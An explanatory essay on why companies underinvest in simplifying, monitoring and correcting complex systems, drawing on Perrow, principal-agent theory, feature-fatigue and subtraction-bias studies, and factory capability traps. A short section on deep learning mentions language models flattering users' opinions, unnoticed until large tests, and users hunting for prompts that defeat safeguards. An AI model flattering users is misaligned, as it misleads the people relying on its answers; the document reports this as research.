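# Incentives for simpler, more observable and more controllable automated systems

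## What simplification, observability and feedback are, and why companies underinvest in them

Companies that build or run complex automated systems, such as chemical plants, airliners, bank networks, software services and AI agents, divide their money and staff between adding functions that customers pay for and making the existing system easier to understand, monitor and correct. Work on the existing system rarely brings in revenue directly, and companies often postpone it, sometimes until after an accident. Economists explain this by pointing out that a company pays the whole cost of such work but usually bears only part of the loss it would prevent, and that it rewards staff mostly for measurable output.

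Simplification means removing parts, options or interactions from a system so that fewer unforeseen combinations can occur. Observability is how well the people or programs monitoring a system can work out its internal state from its outputs. Controllability is how well an operator can move a system from its current state to a desired one, including stopping it. Feedback is information about what a system did that reaches someone able and motivated to correct it, soon enough for the correction to help. The developer designs and changes a system, and the operator runs it, though one company may do both.

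### A tank, a valve and a gauge

Suppose a tank ten metres high stores a flammable solvent. A pump fills it through an inlet valve, raising the level two metres an hour, and the operator should close the valve at eight metres. If she doesn't, the solvent will reach the rim an hour later, and any that spills over may catch fire.

A level gauge in the control room makes the tank observable to the operator. Without one, somebody has to walk to the tank, and if the rounds come every two hours, the level can pass eight metres just after one round and the tank can spill an hour before the next. From two gauge readings ten minutes apart, she can also calculate the net flow into the tank, and so notice a leak or a second pipe feeding it. In control engineering's strict sense, a system is observable if its outputs over a period of time are enough to reconstruct its internal state. A gauge stuck at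 seven metres can be worse than no gauge, because nobody walks to the tank any more.

The valve gives her limited controllability. She can use it to stop the rise, but she would need a drain to lower the level. Her control also depends on how quickly she can close the valve. A hand wheel that takes fifty minutes to reach and turn leaves her ten minutes to spare, while a motor that shuts the valve in one minute leaves her nearly the whole hour.

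Now suppose an earlier manager added a bypass pipe with its own valve, to fill the tank faster on busy days. If the bypass is open, the tank will keep filling even after the operator closes the main valve. Two valves that are either open or shut have four combinations, but ten have 1,024, and nobody tests them all. Removing the bypass is simplification. It makes that accident impossible, so no alarm is needed to warn of it.

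Feedback works over a longer period. One day the level reaches 9.7 metres before the operator shuts the valve. The next overflow becomes less likely if, within days, the log reaches an engineer who has the budget to replace the valve and whose standing depends on the tank's record. The valve stays as it is if the log goes into an annual file or to a manager whose bonus depends on throughput.

The bypass is also a case of technical debt, the extra work of maintaining and changing a system later because someone took a shortcut when building it. The programmer Ward Cunningham coined the phrase in 1992. He explained to his boss that a financial program needed rework because code shipped in haste is like a loan, and the extra time that every later change takes is the interest. Borrowers get statements from their lender, but developers often discover technical debt only when they try to change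 something, and this difference matters for incentives. If the company withdraws the product before anyone has to change it, the shortcut saves money.

### Perrow's argument, and the trouble with safeguards

The best-known argument that complexity itself causes accidents comes from Charles Perrow, a Yale sociologist who began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He identified two properties of dangerous systems, interactive complexity and tight coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines interactive complexity as the potential for unplanned interactions between components, which lead to sequences of events that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling means that parts are linked so directly that a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. AHRQ PSNet's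 *Normal Accidents*, a US health agency's note on Perrow's book, emphasizes that a tightly coupled process must finish within a certain period once it starts. If the solvent tank feeds a reactor directly, shutting the tank's outlet starves the reactor within seconds. A buffer tank would loosen the coupling and give the operator time to think.

Perrow argues that every large system contains some faults at any moment, such as a design mistake, a worn part, a bad procedure or a tired operator, and that occasionally two or more of them coincide in a way no designer expected. In his account, complexity keeps the operators from seeing what is going on, and tight coupling spreads the failure before they have worked it out. More planning does not solve this because there are too many combinations to plan for. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), Perrow reserves the term "normal accident" for cases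 where "everyone tries very hard to play safe" and the system fails anyway. His remedy is to divide the system into modules so that a failure in one stays there, which also lets engineers test them separately. He would abandon any system that could cause a catastrophe and can't be divided this way, and he includes existing nuclear plants among these.

That strict definition excludes most of the famous disasters. Perrow himself says that neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima was a normal accident, and he attributes Bhopal, the Exxon Valdez and BP's Gulf of Mexico oil spill to management failures that complexity and coupling aided but did not cause. TEPCO, the utility that ran the Fukushima plant, admitted in November 2012 that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. Perrow's concession is more useful for a study of incentives than his theory of inevitability, because better incentives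 could not have prevented an inevitable accident, but when a company ignored a warning, we can ask what it stood to gain by doing so.

Simpler systems are not always safer. Engineers add a second gauge, a relief valve and a back-up pump because single parts fail, so stripping the tank down to the fewest possible parts would make it more dangerous. If each of two gauges fails on one day in a hundred, and they fail independently, both fail on only one day in ten thousand.

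Perrow counters in *Normal Accidents* that precautions add to complexity and may create new categories of accident; at Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped to produce the meltdown. Dulac and colleagues give a clearer example. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. The one-in-ten-thousand figure also holds only if the gauges fail independently, and two gauges on the same power supply do not.

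People can also cancel the benefits of redundancy. The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, asked why more guards at nuclear sites might produce less security. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists Sagan's three reasons, which are common-mode error (one cause defeats several safeguards at once), social shirking (each guard relies on the others) and overcompensation (people who feel protected take more risks). Ghaffarzadegan then simulated adding guards to a generic security system, and the results supported two of the three. Such a simulation can test whether the reasoning is coherent, but not how often the problem occurs at real sites. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, makes roughly the same criticism of Sagan's argument, saying it proves that the number of guards needs careful thought but doesn't show that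 extra guards would bring no substantial benefit.

Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's argument about redundancy but reject his pessimism, because he considers no other engineering remedy. Many of the alternatives add no complexity, and in their view the most cost-effective ones often reduce it. These alternatives include replacing a hazardous material, removing unnecessary complexity, decoupling, designing for controllability, monitoring, and interlocks that block unsafe combinations. Their best example is air traffic control, where designers divided the airspace into sectors with few, carefully limited handovers, and kept aircraft far enough apart that controllers can correct a mistake before it does harm. They refer readers to *Safeware*, Leveson's own earlier book, for the ranking by cost, so the ranking counts as the judgement of experienced engineers.

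A safeguard is worth adding, even though it means more parts, when the hazard it removes outweighs the risk from the interactions it introduces. Removing a dangerous interaction is usually better than guarding against it. The tank's owner should therefore remove the bypass before paying for a bypass alarm, but should still buy the second gauge and put it on a separate power supply. Dulac and colleagues also note that designers often choose tightly coupled, complex designs because these often allow more functionality and efficiency, even though simpler ones can usually achieve the same basic goals.

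### Whether the argument carries over to deep learning

Engineers know what each part of a tank is for, but nobody designs the individual parts of a neural network, whose connections form during training. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argues in *Complex Systems Are Hard to Control* that deep learning systems, like traffic, ecosystems and financial markets, are complex adaptive systems, in which many interacting components adapt to their surroundings and to each other.

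Emergence and feedback loops make such systems hard to control. Emergence means that an engineer cannot easily derive the behaviour of the whole from that of the parts, or trace a failure to one of them. In a feedback loop, parts continually influence one another. For example, a city builds highways to relieve congestion, but the new capacity attracts drivers and the congestion comes back worse. Feedback loops are different from feedback in the sense of information for someone who can correct the system.

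Standard engineering tools are much less effective under these conditions. Steinhardt thinks modularity, Perrow's main remedy, is almost impossible where everything interacts. Networks often learn several copies of the same function, and this redundancy makes each copy harder to analyse. He adds that new behaviours appear as developers scale networks up, and that some, such as a tendency to flatter the user's opinions, went unnoticed until researchers ran large automated tests.

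One weakness of the analogy is that drivers in a traffic system have their own aims, while artificial neurons don't. Steinhardt answers that subnetworks might acquire a kind of agency, as compulsions do in a human brain, but this is speculative. His more solid answer is that the users and firms around every deployed model adapt to it, for instance by hunting for prompts that defeat its safeguards. A critical reader replied under the post that the thesis is partly circular, because people tend to call a system complex when they find it hard to understand. The reader added that most of the examples show a single attempt at control, whereas a persistent controller would learn from each failure. Both objections have some merit. The examples also came from GPT-4, and they illustrate the thesis more than they test it.

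If Steinhardt is even partly right, a developer cannot simplify the inside of a network the way a plant owner can remove a pipe. It can still limit what it connects the network to. It can also train for controllability, and Steinhardt suggests teaching models early on to comply with shutdown and to stop pursuing a goal after a certain point. Observability is the main weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, states that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, and that nobody can yet give the quantified assurances against harmful behaviour that mature safety-critical industries often require.

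### When prevention pays the company

Suppose a company can lower the yearly probability of an accident from p to p′ by spending c a year. The accident would cause a total loss L, which includes harm to customers, neighbours and everybody else. The company itself would bear a fraction s of that loss, its private share. A company that simply compares expected costs will invest when

c < (p − p′) × s × L

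Suppose a monitoring team costs $2 million a year and cuts the annual risk of a $500 million accident from 2% to 1%. The team prevents an expected loss of $5 million a year. If the company's private share is 20%, it would save only $1 million a year, so it declines to fund the team, even though society as a whole would gain $5 million for the $2 million spent. With these numbers, the company invests only if its private share exceeds 40%.

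The private share falls below 100% because outsiders suffer much of the harm and courts may be unable to trace it to a cause. Bankruptcy also caps a company's losses at what the company is worth, so one worth $100 million can bear at most 20% of the cost of a $500 million accident. Liability law, such as the European Union's new product rules, is one way to raise the private share.

Delay further weakens the company's incentive to invest. If it pays now and the saving arrives in five years, then at a discount rate of 10% a year its $1 million is worth about $620,000 today. The private share it needs to justify investing rises from 40% to about 64%. Society's $5 million falls to about $3.1 million, which still exceeds the cost.

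Prevention can be worth its cost to the company alone. A monitoring team costs money every year, whereas removing the bypass costs money once and lowers the risk from then on. If the removal costs $2 million and saves the company $1 million a year, two years of savings are worth $1.74 million today and three years are worth $2.49 million. An owner who looks three years ahead would therefore pay for it unprompted, but a manager who expects to change jobs within two years would not. Simplification can also make later changes cheaper, and that benefit goes entirely to the company. The condition omits this benefit, so it understates the company's financial reason to simplify when technical debt is heavy.

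A harder problem is that the company rarely knows p or p′. A plant with a 2% yearly risk of an accident has an 82% chance of going ten years without one, and at a 1% risk the chance is 90%. The owner therefore learns almost nothing from an accident-free decade about whether the $2 million a year lowered the risk. The spending is easy to cut because the owner sees it in every budget but may never see its result.

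Bengio and colleagues describe the same mismatch among AI developers and call it a market failure. Private actors have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many harms from AI fall on third parties; their example is the victim of a non-consensual intimate image made with an AI system. In terms of the condition, s is small and L arrives late. Competition also raises c, because a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. It is unclear whether existing liability law can correct this, since model developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility, and outsiders can't see how a developer manages its risks. Bengio and colleagues hedge much of this (market dynamics "may" create the mismatch). Their report reviews other people's research, and they don't estimate s for any company.

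### Why effort goes to what someone can measure

The investment condition treats the company as a single decision-maker, but in practice employees decide how to spend their hours, and the company rewards them for what it can observe. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes what happens when a job has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. One of its first examples is a factory worker who must both produce output and look after the machine. If the employer pays him by the piece, he may produce more and neglect the machine.

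In the model, an employer pays a wage w = αx + β, where β is a fixed sum, x is a noisy measure of performance, and α is the reward per unit of x. The worker has limited attention to divide among tasks, and giving more to one makes it harder to attend to the others. He is willing to work up to a certain total without extra reward, and within that total he will divide his time as instructed.

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the care and attention to detail without which the job is worth nothing to her. If α is positive, so that the builder earns more for finishing on time, he puts all his effort into speed and the job is worthless. If α is negative, he neglects speed. If α is zero, he works as much as he is willing to without incentive pay and divides his effort between speed and care as she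 asks. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage, even if the builder does not mind risk. Measuring speed accurately does not change this result, because the problem is that she cannot measure care.

Few jobs are that extreme, and the model has a more general formula. When the second task yields no measure, the best reward for the first is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one task makes further effort on the other harder for the worker, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the corresponding rates within each task. The denominator lowers the reward when the worker dislikes risk (r) and the measure is noisy (σ₁²). The numerator matters more here. Let the first task be shipping features and the second preventing accidents, with C₁₂/C₂₂ equal to one half. If extra effort on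 either task is worth 1, the numerator is 0.5, half of what it would be if the tasks did not compete. If extra effort on prevention is worth 2 and extra effort on features is still worth 1, the numerator is zero and the company should pay no bonus for features.

A software company that promotes engineers for features shipped has set α₁ well above that level, unless accidents matter little to it. Its promotion committee has no record of the accidents that engineers prevented. The same effect can arise without financial incentives. Dulac and colleagues recount that, before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA gave its shuttle employees screensavers that counted down to a launch milestone for the space station, while its managers were saying that safety came first. Once effort has moved to output, the neglected equipment or code may also slow that output, a cycle researchers call the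 capability trap.

The direct evidence for the theory comes from sales work rather than safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms in which the difficulty of measuring an individual's sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales force instead of hiring independent representatives. This fits the theory, because employees usually work under weaker incentives than contractors. The research does not measure how much accident prevention any firm loses because of its bonus scheme.

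Besides weaker bonuses, Holmstrom and Milgrom propose dividing the work, so that one person does the easily measured tasks for strong rewards and another does the rest for a steadier wage. This can work well in a factory, where piece rates for machine operators do less damage if a separate crew maintains the machines. It works only where the company can separate the two kinds of task, and observability is easier to separate than simplification. A different team can install a gauge or read the logs, but an engineer who adds a feature in doing so decides how complicated the system will be, and a colleague on a fixed wage can at best simplify it afterwards.

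## Experiments on why features are added and seldom removed

Bonus schemes help to explain why staff neglect work that nobody measures, but not why customers want so many features or why an engineer who is free to simplify a design so often adds to it. Marketing experiments have found that buyers choose products with more features than they later enjoy using. In psychology experiments, people trying to improve something often overlooked the option of removing a part.

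### What buyers chose before and after use

Feature creep is the build-up of functions in a product until it becomes hard to use. The obvious explanation is that buyers want more features. *Feature Fatigue* (Thompson, Hamilton and Rust, 2005) tested this in three studies with web-based digital players, each with between 130 and 190 undergraduates, according to CBS News.

In the first study, participants judged models with different numbers of features. They expected the models with more features to be more capable but harder to use, and still tended to choose them. Expertise made no difference to this preference, according to *Feature Fatigue*, AcaWiki's summary of the research. In the second study, participants chose the features for their own player. Most chose many, although they again expected each addition to make the player harder to use.

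The third study let participants use the players. Before use, 66% preferred the model with the most features, but afterwards 56% preferred a simpler one, according to the Smith School (2006), the business school where the research took place. The share favouring the most features therefore fell to 44%. With samples of this size, each figure has a margin of error of roughly seven to nine points, so the fall is probably real, but it is less certain that most such buyers would end up preferring the simpler player.

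Participants knew from the start that features make a product harder to use, but they gave this too little weight until they had to operate the product. The difference between not knowing about the difficulty and underweighting it matters for any remedy that relies on informing buyers.

Buyers also respond to how a product's features relate to one another. *Marketers Can Manage 'Feature Creep'*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a later study in which participants rated the usability of a smart-home system with many features at 3.56 when the features were very different from one another and at 4.13 when they were similar. Participants expected closely interrelated features to make a product harder to operate but also more capable. Customers therefore seem to see connections between features as a benefit, even though these connections can also create the unplanned interactions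 that Perrow blamed for accidents.

### Why maximising first sales leads to too many features

Thompson and colleagues also built a mathematical model from these results. In the model, if a company chooses the number of features that maximizes first purchases, it includes too many. The best number falls as future sales matter more to the company.

Let n be the number of features and let capability be C = 20n − n²/2, so that each feature adds a little less than the one before. Each feature also costs four points of usability, so U = −4n. In the shop, a buyer gives capability double weight, and the product's appeal to her is

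2C + U = 36n − n²

which is highest at 18 features. Once she has used the product for a while, she gives capability only half weight. Her satisfaction is then

C/2 + U = 6n − n²/4

which is highest at 12 features. A company that lives on first sales builds the product with 18 features, and the buyer ends up with a satisfaction of 27 when she could have had 36.

If satisfied buyers come back, the company should maximise the first expression plus k times the second, where k measures how much later purchases matter to its profit. The best number of features is then

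n = (36 + 6k) / (2 + k/2)

This gives 16 features when k is 2 and 14 when k is 8. The number never quite falls to 12, because the company still has to win the first sale.

Most of the incentive problem comes from a low k. It is close to zero for a product that people buy once and don't discuss with other buyers. It is also low for a manager who will have moved to another job before the customers return. Experientia's *Defeating feature fatigue* quotes the *Harvard Business Review*'s advice to maximise the present value of the profit from a typical customer over time. *Alleviating feature fatigue in product development based on the bass model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2015) presents a planning tool for the same trade-off, which estimates early in development how adding features would affect long-term profit. These recommendations don't show how many companies follow them.

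Sellers may already bear some of the cost through returned goods. Human Factors International, a usability consultancy, cites a trade association's figure that only one in six returns of complex products was due to a fault or breakage, and says most of the rest came back because people couldn't operate them. The figure deserves some caution because the consultancy sells usability advice. If it is roughly right, returns give sellers much faster feedback than repeat sales do.

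Even a very large k would leave out harm to outsiders, because the model counts only the satisfaction of buyers.

### Why designers overlook removal

Customer demand cannot fully explain why features are added, because people also add things that no customer has asked for. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, 2021) reports eight experiments on how people change objects, designs and ideas.

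In one of these experiments, participants saw a Lego structure in which a single block at one corner held up a flat roof above a figurine. They were offered a dollar to make the roof strong enough to hold a masonry brick, less ten cents for each piece they added. As Converse explains in the University of Virginia's *When It Comes to Problem-Solving*, most people first thought of adding three blocks under the roof, which cost them 30 cents. They could have removed the corner block for free and let the roof rest flat on the base, which would still have left enough room for the figurine.

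Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense* reports that only 40 of 98 participants (41%) removed the block. The researchers told another 99 people that adding a piece cost ten cents "but removing pieces is free", and 60 of them (61%) removed it. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large in groups of this size. Both groups faced the same prices, so the extra words only brought the option of removal to mind.

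In another task, participants had to make a partly coloured grid of 100 squares symmetrical with as few changes as possible. Of 94 people, 73 added coloured squares, 18 removed some and three kept the same number. In a version where removal was the better solution, three practice rounds led more people to find it. Fewer people found it when unrelated information competed for their attention.

Adams and colleagues conclude that people search for additions by default and often stop before considering removing anything. If so, a financial incentive to simplify may not be enough. The charge of ten cents a brick was a tax on complexity, and more than half of the first group paid it without noticing the free alternative. The sums were small, though, and a larger charge might have made people look harder.

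Hal Arkes, a decision researcher who was not involved in the experiments, told Science News that organisations also discourage removal because leaders make friends by adding people and money and enemies by cutting them. A reminder to consider removal does not change that incentive.

### Attempts to repeat the result

The evidence for a general bias toward adding is mixed. The entry *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* in FORRT's replication database lists one successful replication. In that study, Fillon and colleagues (2022) collected 1,155 ideas for adding something and 297 for removing something.

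Fischer, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *More Instructions Make Fewer Subtractions*, objected among other things that the instructions in the original tasks always mentioned adding before removing, and that the grids started with fewer filled squares than empty ones. Either could tilt people towards adding. Meyvis and Yoon (2021), in *Adding is favoured over subtracting in problem solving*, accepted the finding but doubted that it always holds, because when people imagine how events could have gone differently, they more readily undo something they did than add something they failed to do.

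In *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024) repeated the Lego and grid tasks with Swedish and American adults and added a group of Swedish children. Alternating the order of "add" and "take away" in the instructions made no difference in the Lego task. That task showed a bias toward adding only when the researchers grouped people who both added and removed bricks with those who only added. On neutral grids, adults showed no preference for adding. Swedish adults were more likely than Americans to remove pieces, and the children added more than the adults on the grids.

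This is only a partial failure to replicate. Just 55 adults did the Lego task, too few to rule out a moderate bias. The instructions also told everyone they could take bricks away, which resembles the reminder that raised removal from 41% to 61% in the original study. Juvrud and colleagues also had participants play a computer game in which a door opened when they put the right blocks on a platform or took them off. Players tended to solve the final room with whichever method they had practised. The default seems fairly easy to shift with reminders or practice, and it probably varies with the task.

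### Whether language models add too

Language models learn from human writing, which contains more words for increase than for decrease, so they might pick up people's habit of adding. Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, gave two tasks to people and to OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o. One was a symmetry puzzle on a grid of 16 squares, which they had to solve in words. The other was to edit a summary of a newspaper article to change its length by a set amount.

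In half the trials of the efficiency comparison, adding and removing took equal effort. In the other half, removing was quicker. For the summary, a participant could cut six words or add 18. The table gives the share of answers in which participants added something.

| Task and participants | Equal effort | Removing quicker |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, first study: people | 66% | 29% |
| Grid, first study: GPT-4 | 54% | 69% |
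| Summary, first study: people | 57% | 39% |
| Summary, first study: GPT-4 | 78% | 91% |
| Grid, second study: people | 69% | 40% |
| Grid, second study: GPT-4o | 96% | 96% |
| Summary, second study: people | 63% | 50% |
| Summary, second study: GPT-4o | 99% | 94% |

When removing was quicker, people added less in both tasks and both studies, while GPT-4 added more. GPT-4o almost always added, regardless of the effort involved. GPT-4 also added words to the summary more often when told to "improve" it rather than "edit" it (96% of answers versus 76%).

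The models did badly on these tasks, which makes the percentages harder to interpret. GPT-4 solved hardly any of the grids, and fewer than one in ten of GPT-4o's summaries met the length rule. But GPT-4o usually drew a grid as well as describing its changes, and about two-thirds of the drawings were correct. Among correct answers, 95% of GPT-4o's added squares, compared with 47% of people's. Confusion therefore can't explain the whole gap between GPT-4o and people on the grid task, though it might explain the gap on the summaries. The human figures also have a weakness, because Uhler and colleagues had to discard more than half of people's answers to the grid task in each study.

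In *More is More*, Santagata and De Nobili (2024) had earlier found a preference for adding in most of the models and tasks they tried. The preference weakened when they asked models to improve soup recipes that already had many ingredients. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also tended to shorten summaries when asked to improve them, the opposite of what GPT-4 did in Uhler and colleagues' study, so the preference varies between models. All these models were old by 2026, and neither team tested software, so the results don't establish whether AI coding tools make programs more complicated.

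### When buyers reward simplicity

The feature fatigue studies show only that students choosing a media player overrated features until they had used it. None of the students was negotiating a contract or buying a product that could injure people. A hospital or an airline can test a system for months before paying, ask for failure records and write penalties for downtime into the contract, which should give usability and reliability more weight. But the person who approves the purchase of a large organisation's new system often won't operate it, and may never have the experience that changed the students' minds. The experiments don't show which effect is larger.

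The Lego and grid tasks also leave out the work of checking whether a part can be removed. Everyone could see what the corner block did, and no one depended on it. An engineer who wants to remove a part from a working system has to find out why it is there and who still relies on it, which costs money even when the engineer readily thinks of removing it.

Repeat purchases reward a simpler product only after the first buyers have paid for it and used it. A company can gain earlier only if buyers learn about the benefit before they choose. In the Smith School announcement, Rust advised consumers to try a product and compare several before buying. CBS News' *Defeating Feature Fatigue* passes on similar advice to companies, including longer trials and "recommendation agents" that ask customers what they need. The third study by Thompson and colleagues is indirect evidence for trials, since use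 reduced the preference for the most features by 22 points. A published usability score might achieve less, because the students already expected the feature-heavy players to be harder to use and picked them anyway. The maker of a simple product has good reason to offer a trial, but a rival whose product sells on its list of features does not.

Trials also help buyers judge everyday usability much better than the risk of rare accidents. If a product has a 2% chance of a serious accident each year, a buyer who tries it for a month has about one chance in 600 of seeing one. Records from 1,000 owners over a year would show about 20 accidents, compared with about 10 for a product with half the risk, and a buyer could use that difference to choose between them. But someone has to collect and publish the records before the sale, and the seller of the more dangerous product has little reason to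 do so.

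## Factories and software teams that cut improvement work to meet targets

Companies also neglect upkeep when they would bear almost the whole loss themselves. A factory that skips maintenance suffers its own breakdowns, so the investment condition alone would not predict much neglect. Yet Nelson Repenning and John Sterman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found such neglect in most of the organisations they studied over a decade. Their 2001 paper, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened*, draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as chemicals, oil, cars and semiconductors, and traces the neglect to a cycle they call the capability trap.

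### How the trap works

The output of a process depends on how many hours people work and how much they produce in each hour:

output = hours worked × capability

Maintenance, training and tracing defects to their causes build capability slowly, and usually after a delay. Capability decays as machines wear and procedures go out of date. An extra hour of production yields one hour's output, but an hour of successful improvement raises the output of every later hour until the gain wears off.

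Repenning and Sterman describe four loops that can start when output falls short of a manager's target.

| Loop | Chain of effects |
|---|---|
| Work harder | Manager presses for more hours → output rises at once → gap narrows |
| Work smarter | Staff spend more time on improvement → capability rises after a delay → gap narrows |
| Shortcuts | Staff skip improvement to free hours for production → output rises at once → gap narrows |
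| Reinvestment | Staff skip improvement → capability decays → output falls → gap widens → staff skip more improvement |

The reinvestment loop is the only one that reinforces itself, and it can raise or lower capability. If capability rises, staff reach the target with time to spare, which they can use for further improvement. In most of the organisations the loop lowered capability, because overtime has a limit and shortcuts work immediately. This can happen without anyone deciding against maintenance. Staff postpone it until the rush is over, and the lower capability then causes the next rush.

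A manufacturing supervisor at a car company described team leaders whose lines were producing 20% scrap. When she suggested stopping to fix the fault, they answered, "I can't hit my pack count without running like crazy."

### A quarter without upkeep

Suppose a crew works 40 hours a week, 32 on production and eight on upkeep. It makes one unit per production hour, so its output is 32 units a week. Without upkeep, its capability would decay by 2% a week, and the eight hours exactly offset this.

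A manager now moves the eight hours into production. In the first week the crew makes 40 units, 25% more than before. After that, capability falls by 2% a week, so output in week n is

40 × 0.98ⁿ⁻¹

Output is back to 32 units once capability has fallen to 0.8, which takes ln 0.8 / ln 0.98, or about 11 weeks.

| Period | Units with upkeep | Units without upkeep | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 32 | 40 | +25% |
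| Week 12 | 32 | 32 | 0% |
| First quarter (13 weeks) | 416 | 462 | +11% |
| Second quarter | 416 | 355 | −15% |
| Full year | 1,664 | 1,300 | −22% |

A manager whose bonus depends on quarterly output collects it because output is 11% above its old level. By the end of the quarter, weekly output has dipped slightly below 32, which is small enough to look like ordinary variation. If he then moves to another post, his successor will be in charge during the bad quarter that follows.

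If the successor restores the eight hours of improvement work at the start of the second quarter, that week's output falls from 30.8 units to 24.6, because the crew spends fewer hours on production and its capability has already declined. If the eight hours add the same amount of capability each week as they used to, the crew needs about 34 weeks to regain half the capability it lost in 13. If the successor uses overtime instead, by week 26 the crew would have to work 53 hours to make the 32 units it once made in 32 hours.

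Slower decay hides the damage for longer. If the eight hours of maintenance offset a decay of only 0.5% a week, weekly output stays above the old level for 44 weeks after the cut, and the crew's total output for the first year is 10% higher. Total output since the cut stays ahead for about 94 weeks, so a manager who leaves within that time has a better record than one who kept up the maintenance. The cut can also make sense for the company, for instance on a production line it plans to scrap within months.

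### Why managers blame the workers

Repenning and Sterman explain why managers often learn the opposite lesson from this pattern. Suppose managers need the equivalent of six more productive hours a week from each employee, and they press for it. Employees gain two hours by cutting breaks and web surfing, and take the other four from training and improvement. The managers see only that output has risen by six hours' worth, so they conclude that each employee had been idling for six hours a week, when the true figure was two.

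The fundamental attribution error is the tendency to explain events by people's character and overlook their circumstances. Factory managers are prone to it because they can see the operator who made a defective part, while the poor maintenance procedure that caused the defect may date from months earlier. When capability later falls, they conclude that the workers are slacking again and push them harder. One boss made a project manager phone in every hour until a late prototype worked. The team soon solved the problem, which seemed to prove the boss right, but it had already been working around the clock and the calls had taken time away from the work.

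Workers under this kind of pressure hide their shortcuts. Engineers at one company called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because each concealed known defects, hoping that somebody else's would be discovered first. As a result, the managers who could pay for repairs don't hear about the faults. When managers do discover a shortcut, they take it as evidence that their staff need closer monitoring.

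Promotions reinforce the cycle. Prevented breakdowns, like prevented accidents, leave no record for a promotion committee to reward. An engineer at a car company made this point in the remark that gave the paper its title. Companies promote people who rescue late projects, and those people tend to favour others like themselves. One project leader said this was how he had risen. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy of weaker bonuses for output assumes that the employer knows something valuable is going unmeasured, but a manager in the capability trap may believe that the staff have plenty of time for everything.

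### One executive, two improvement programmes

The most detailed case comes from an American carmaker's electronic components division. *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) compares two programmes that the same executive led there, using company records and 64 interviews with 56 people.

The first aimed to shorten production time. Supervisors had been judged by how busy they kept each worker and machine, so they piled up half-finished parts to keep every machine supplied. The piles delayed feedback, because a machine could turn out many bad parts before anyone at the next step tried to use one. The executive had a sample product traced through the factory. It took 18 days to make, and workers were adding something to it for only 0.5% of that time. He toured the plants asking why parts had sat on the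 shelf since the previous August. Average production time fell from about 15 days in 1988 to less than one in 1995. Quality improved, and the division freed so much floor space that it no longer needed two of five planned plants.

The executive then became head of the division and tried to reform product development. He wanted 50% more throughput within two years, and management launched many new projects in anticipation. Engineers had to learn the new tools while doing their normal work, and one recalled working from 7 a.m. to 8 p.m. and on weekends. The Systems Thinker's *Superstitious Learning*, a short account of the same research, reports that the company achieved about 80% of its goal for switching to computer-aided design but only about 20% of its other aims, which included a library of reusable designs. Managers blamed the engineers' lack of discipline. An engineer said the new process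 was good and hoped to work on a project that used it someday.

Because one executive led both programmes, his ability can't easily explain the difference. The speed of the results probably contributed. The pilot factory more than halved its production time in the first year. Improvements to a process as complex as product development can take several years to produce results, and the engineers had no spare time to wait for them. But Repenning and Sterman deliberately chose one dramatic success and one failure, and interviewed people after both programmes had ended. Their comparison is useful for working out a mechanism, but it can't show how many companies are in the trap.

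### How Du Pont and a BP refinery escaped

In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont found that it was spending 10% to 30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, but its equipment was available 10% to 15% less of the time. Repenning and Sterman trace this kind of decline to cost-cutting that began with the 1973 oil crisis. A chemical plant has to repair critical equipment when it breaks, so managers who needed savings cut preventive work. Breakdowns then increased and took mechanics away from the preventive work that remained.

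A Du Pont team under Winston Ledet built a computer model of the cycle and turned it into a game in which employees ran a simulated plant. Players who put off maintenance kept costs low for a while, but then the plant deteriorated. When players invested in maintenance, costs rose and output fell at first, and both recovered only later. About 1,200 people had played by the end of 1992.

At plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, the average time between pump failures rose by 12% with each doubling of operating experience, compared with 5% at 23 similar plants that did not. Direct maintenance costs fell by 20% in the first group and rose by 7% in the second. This comparison is the best evidence that companies can escape this pattern, but plants did not join the programme at random, and those that joined may have had better managers to begin with. The gains were also vulnerable,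 because company-wide job cuts took away people and time that the plants needed for further improvement, and Ledet took early retirement.

He later worked with a BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, which adopted the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but managers had seen the same initial setback in the game and carried on. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58, and safety incidents and lost hours fell to a quarter of their previous level. The refinery's automatic analysers, which measure the composition of its products, had worked only 75% of the time, and staff didn't trust them. Their availability rose to 97%, and operators began to use them to adjust the flow of products, so the programme improved both observability and output.

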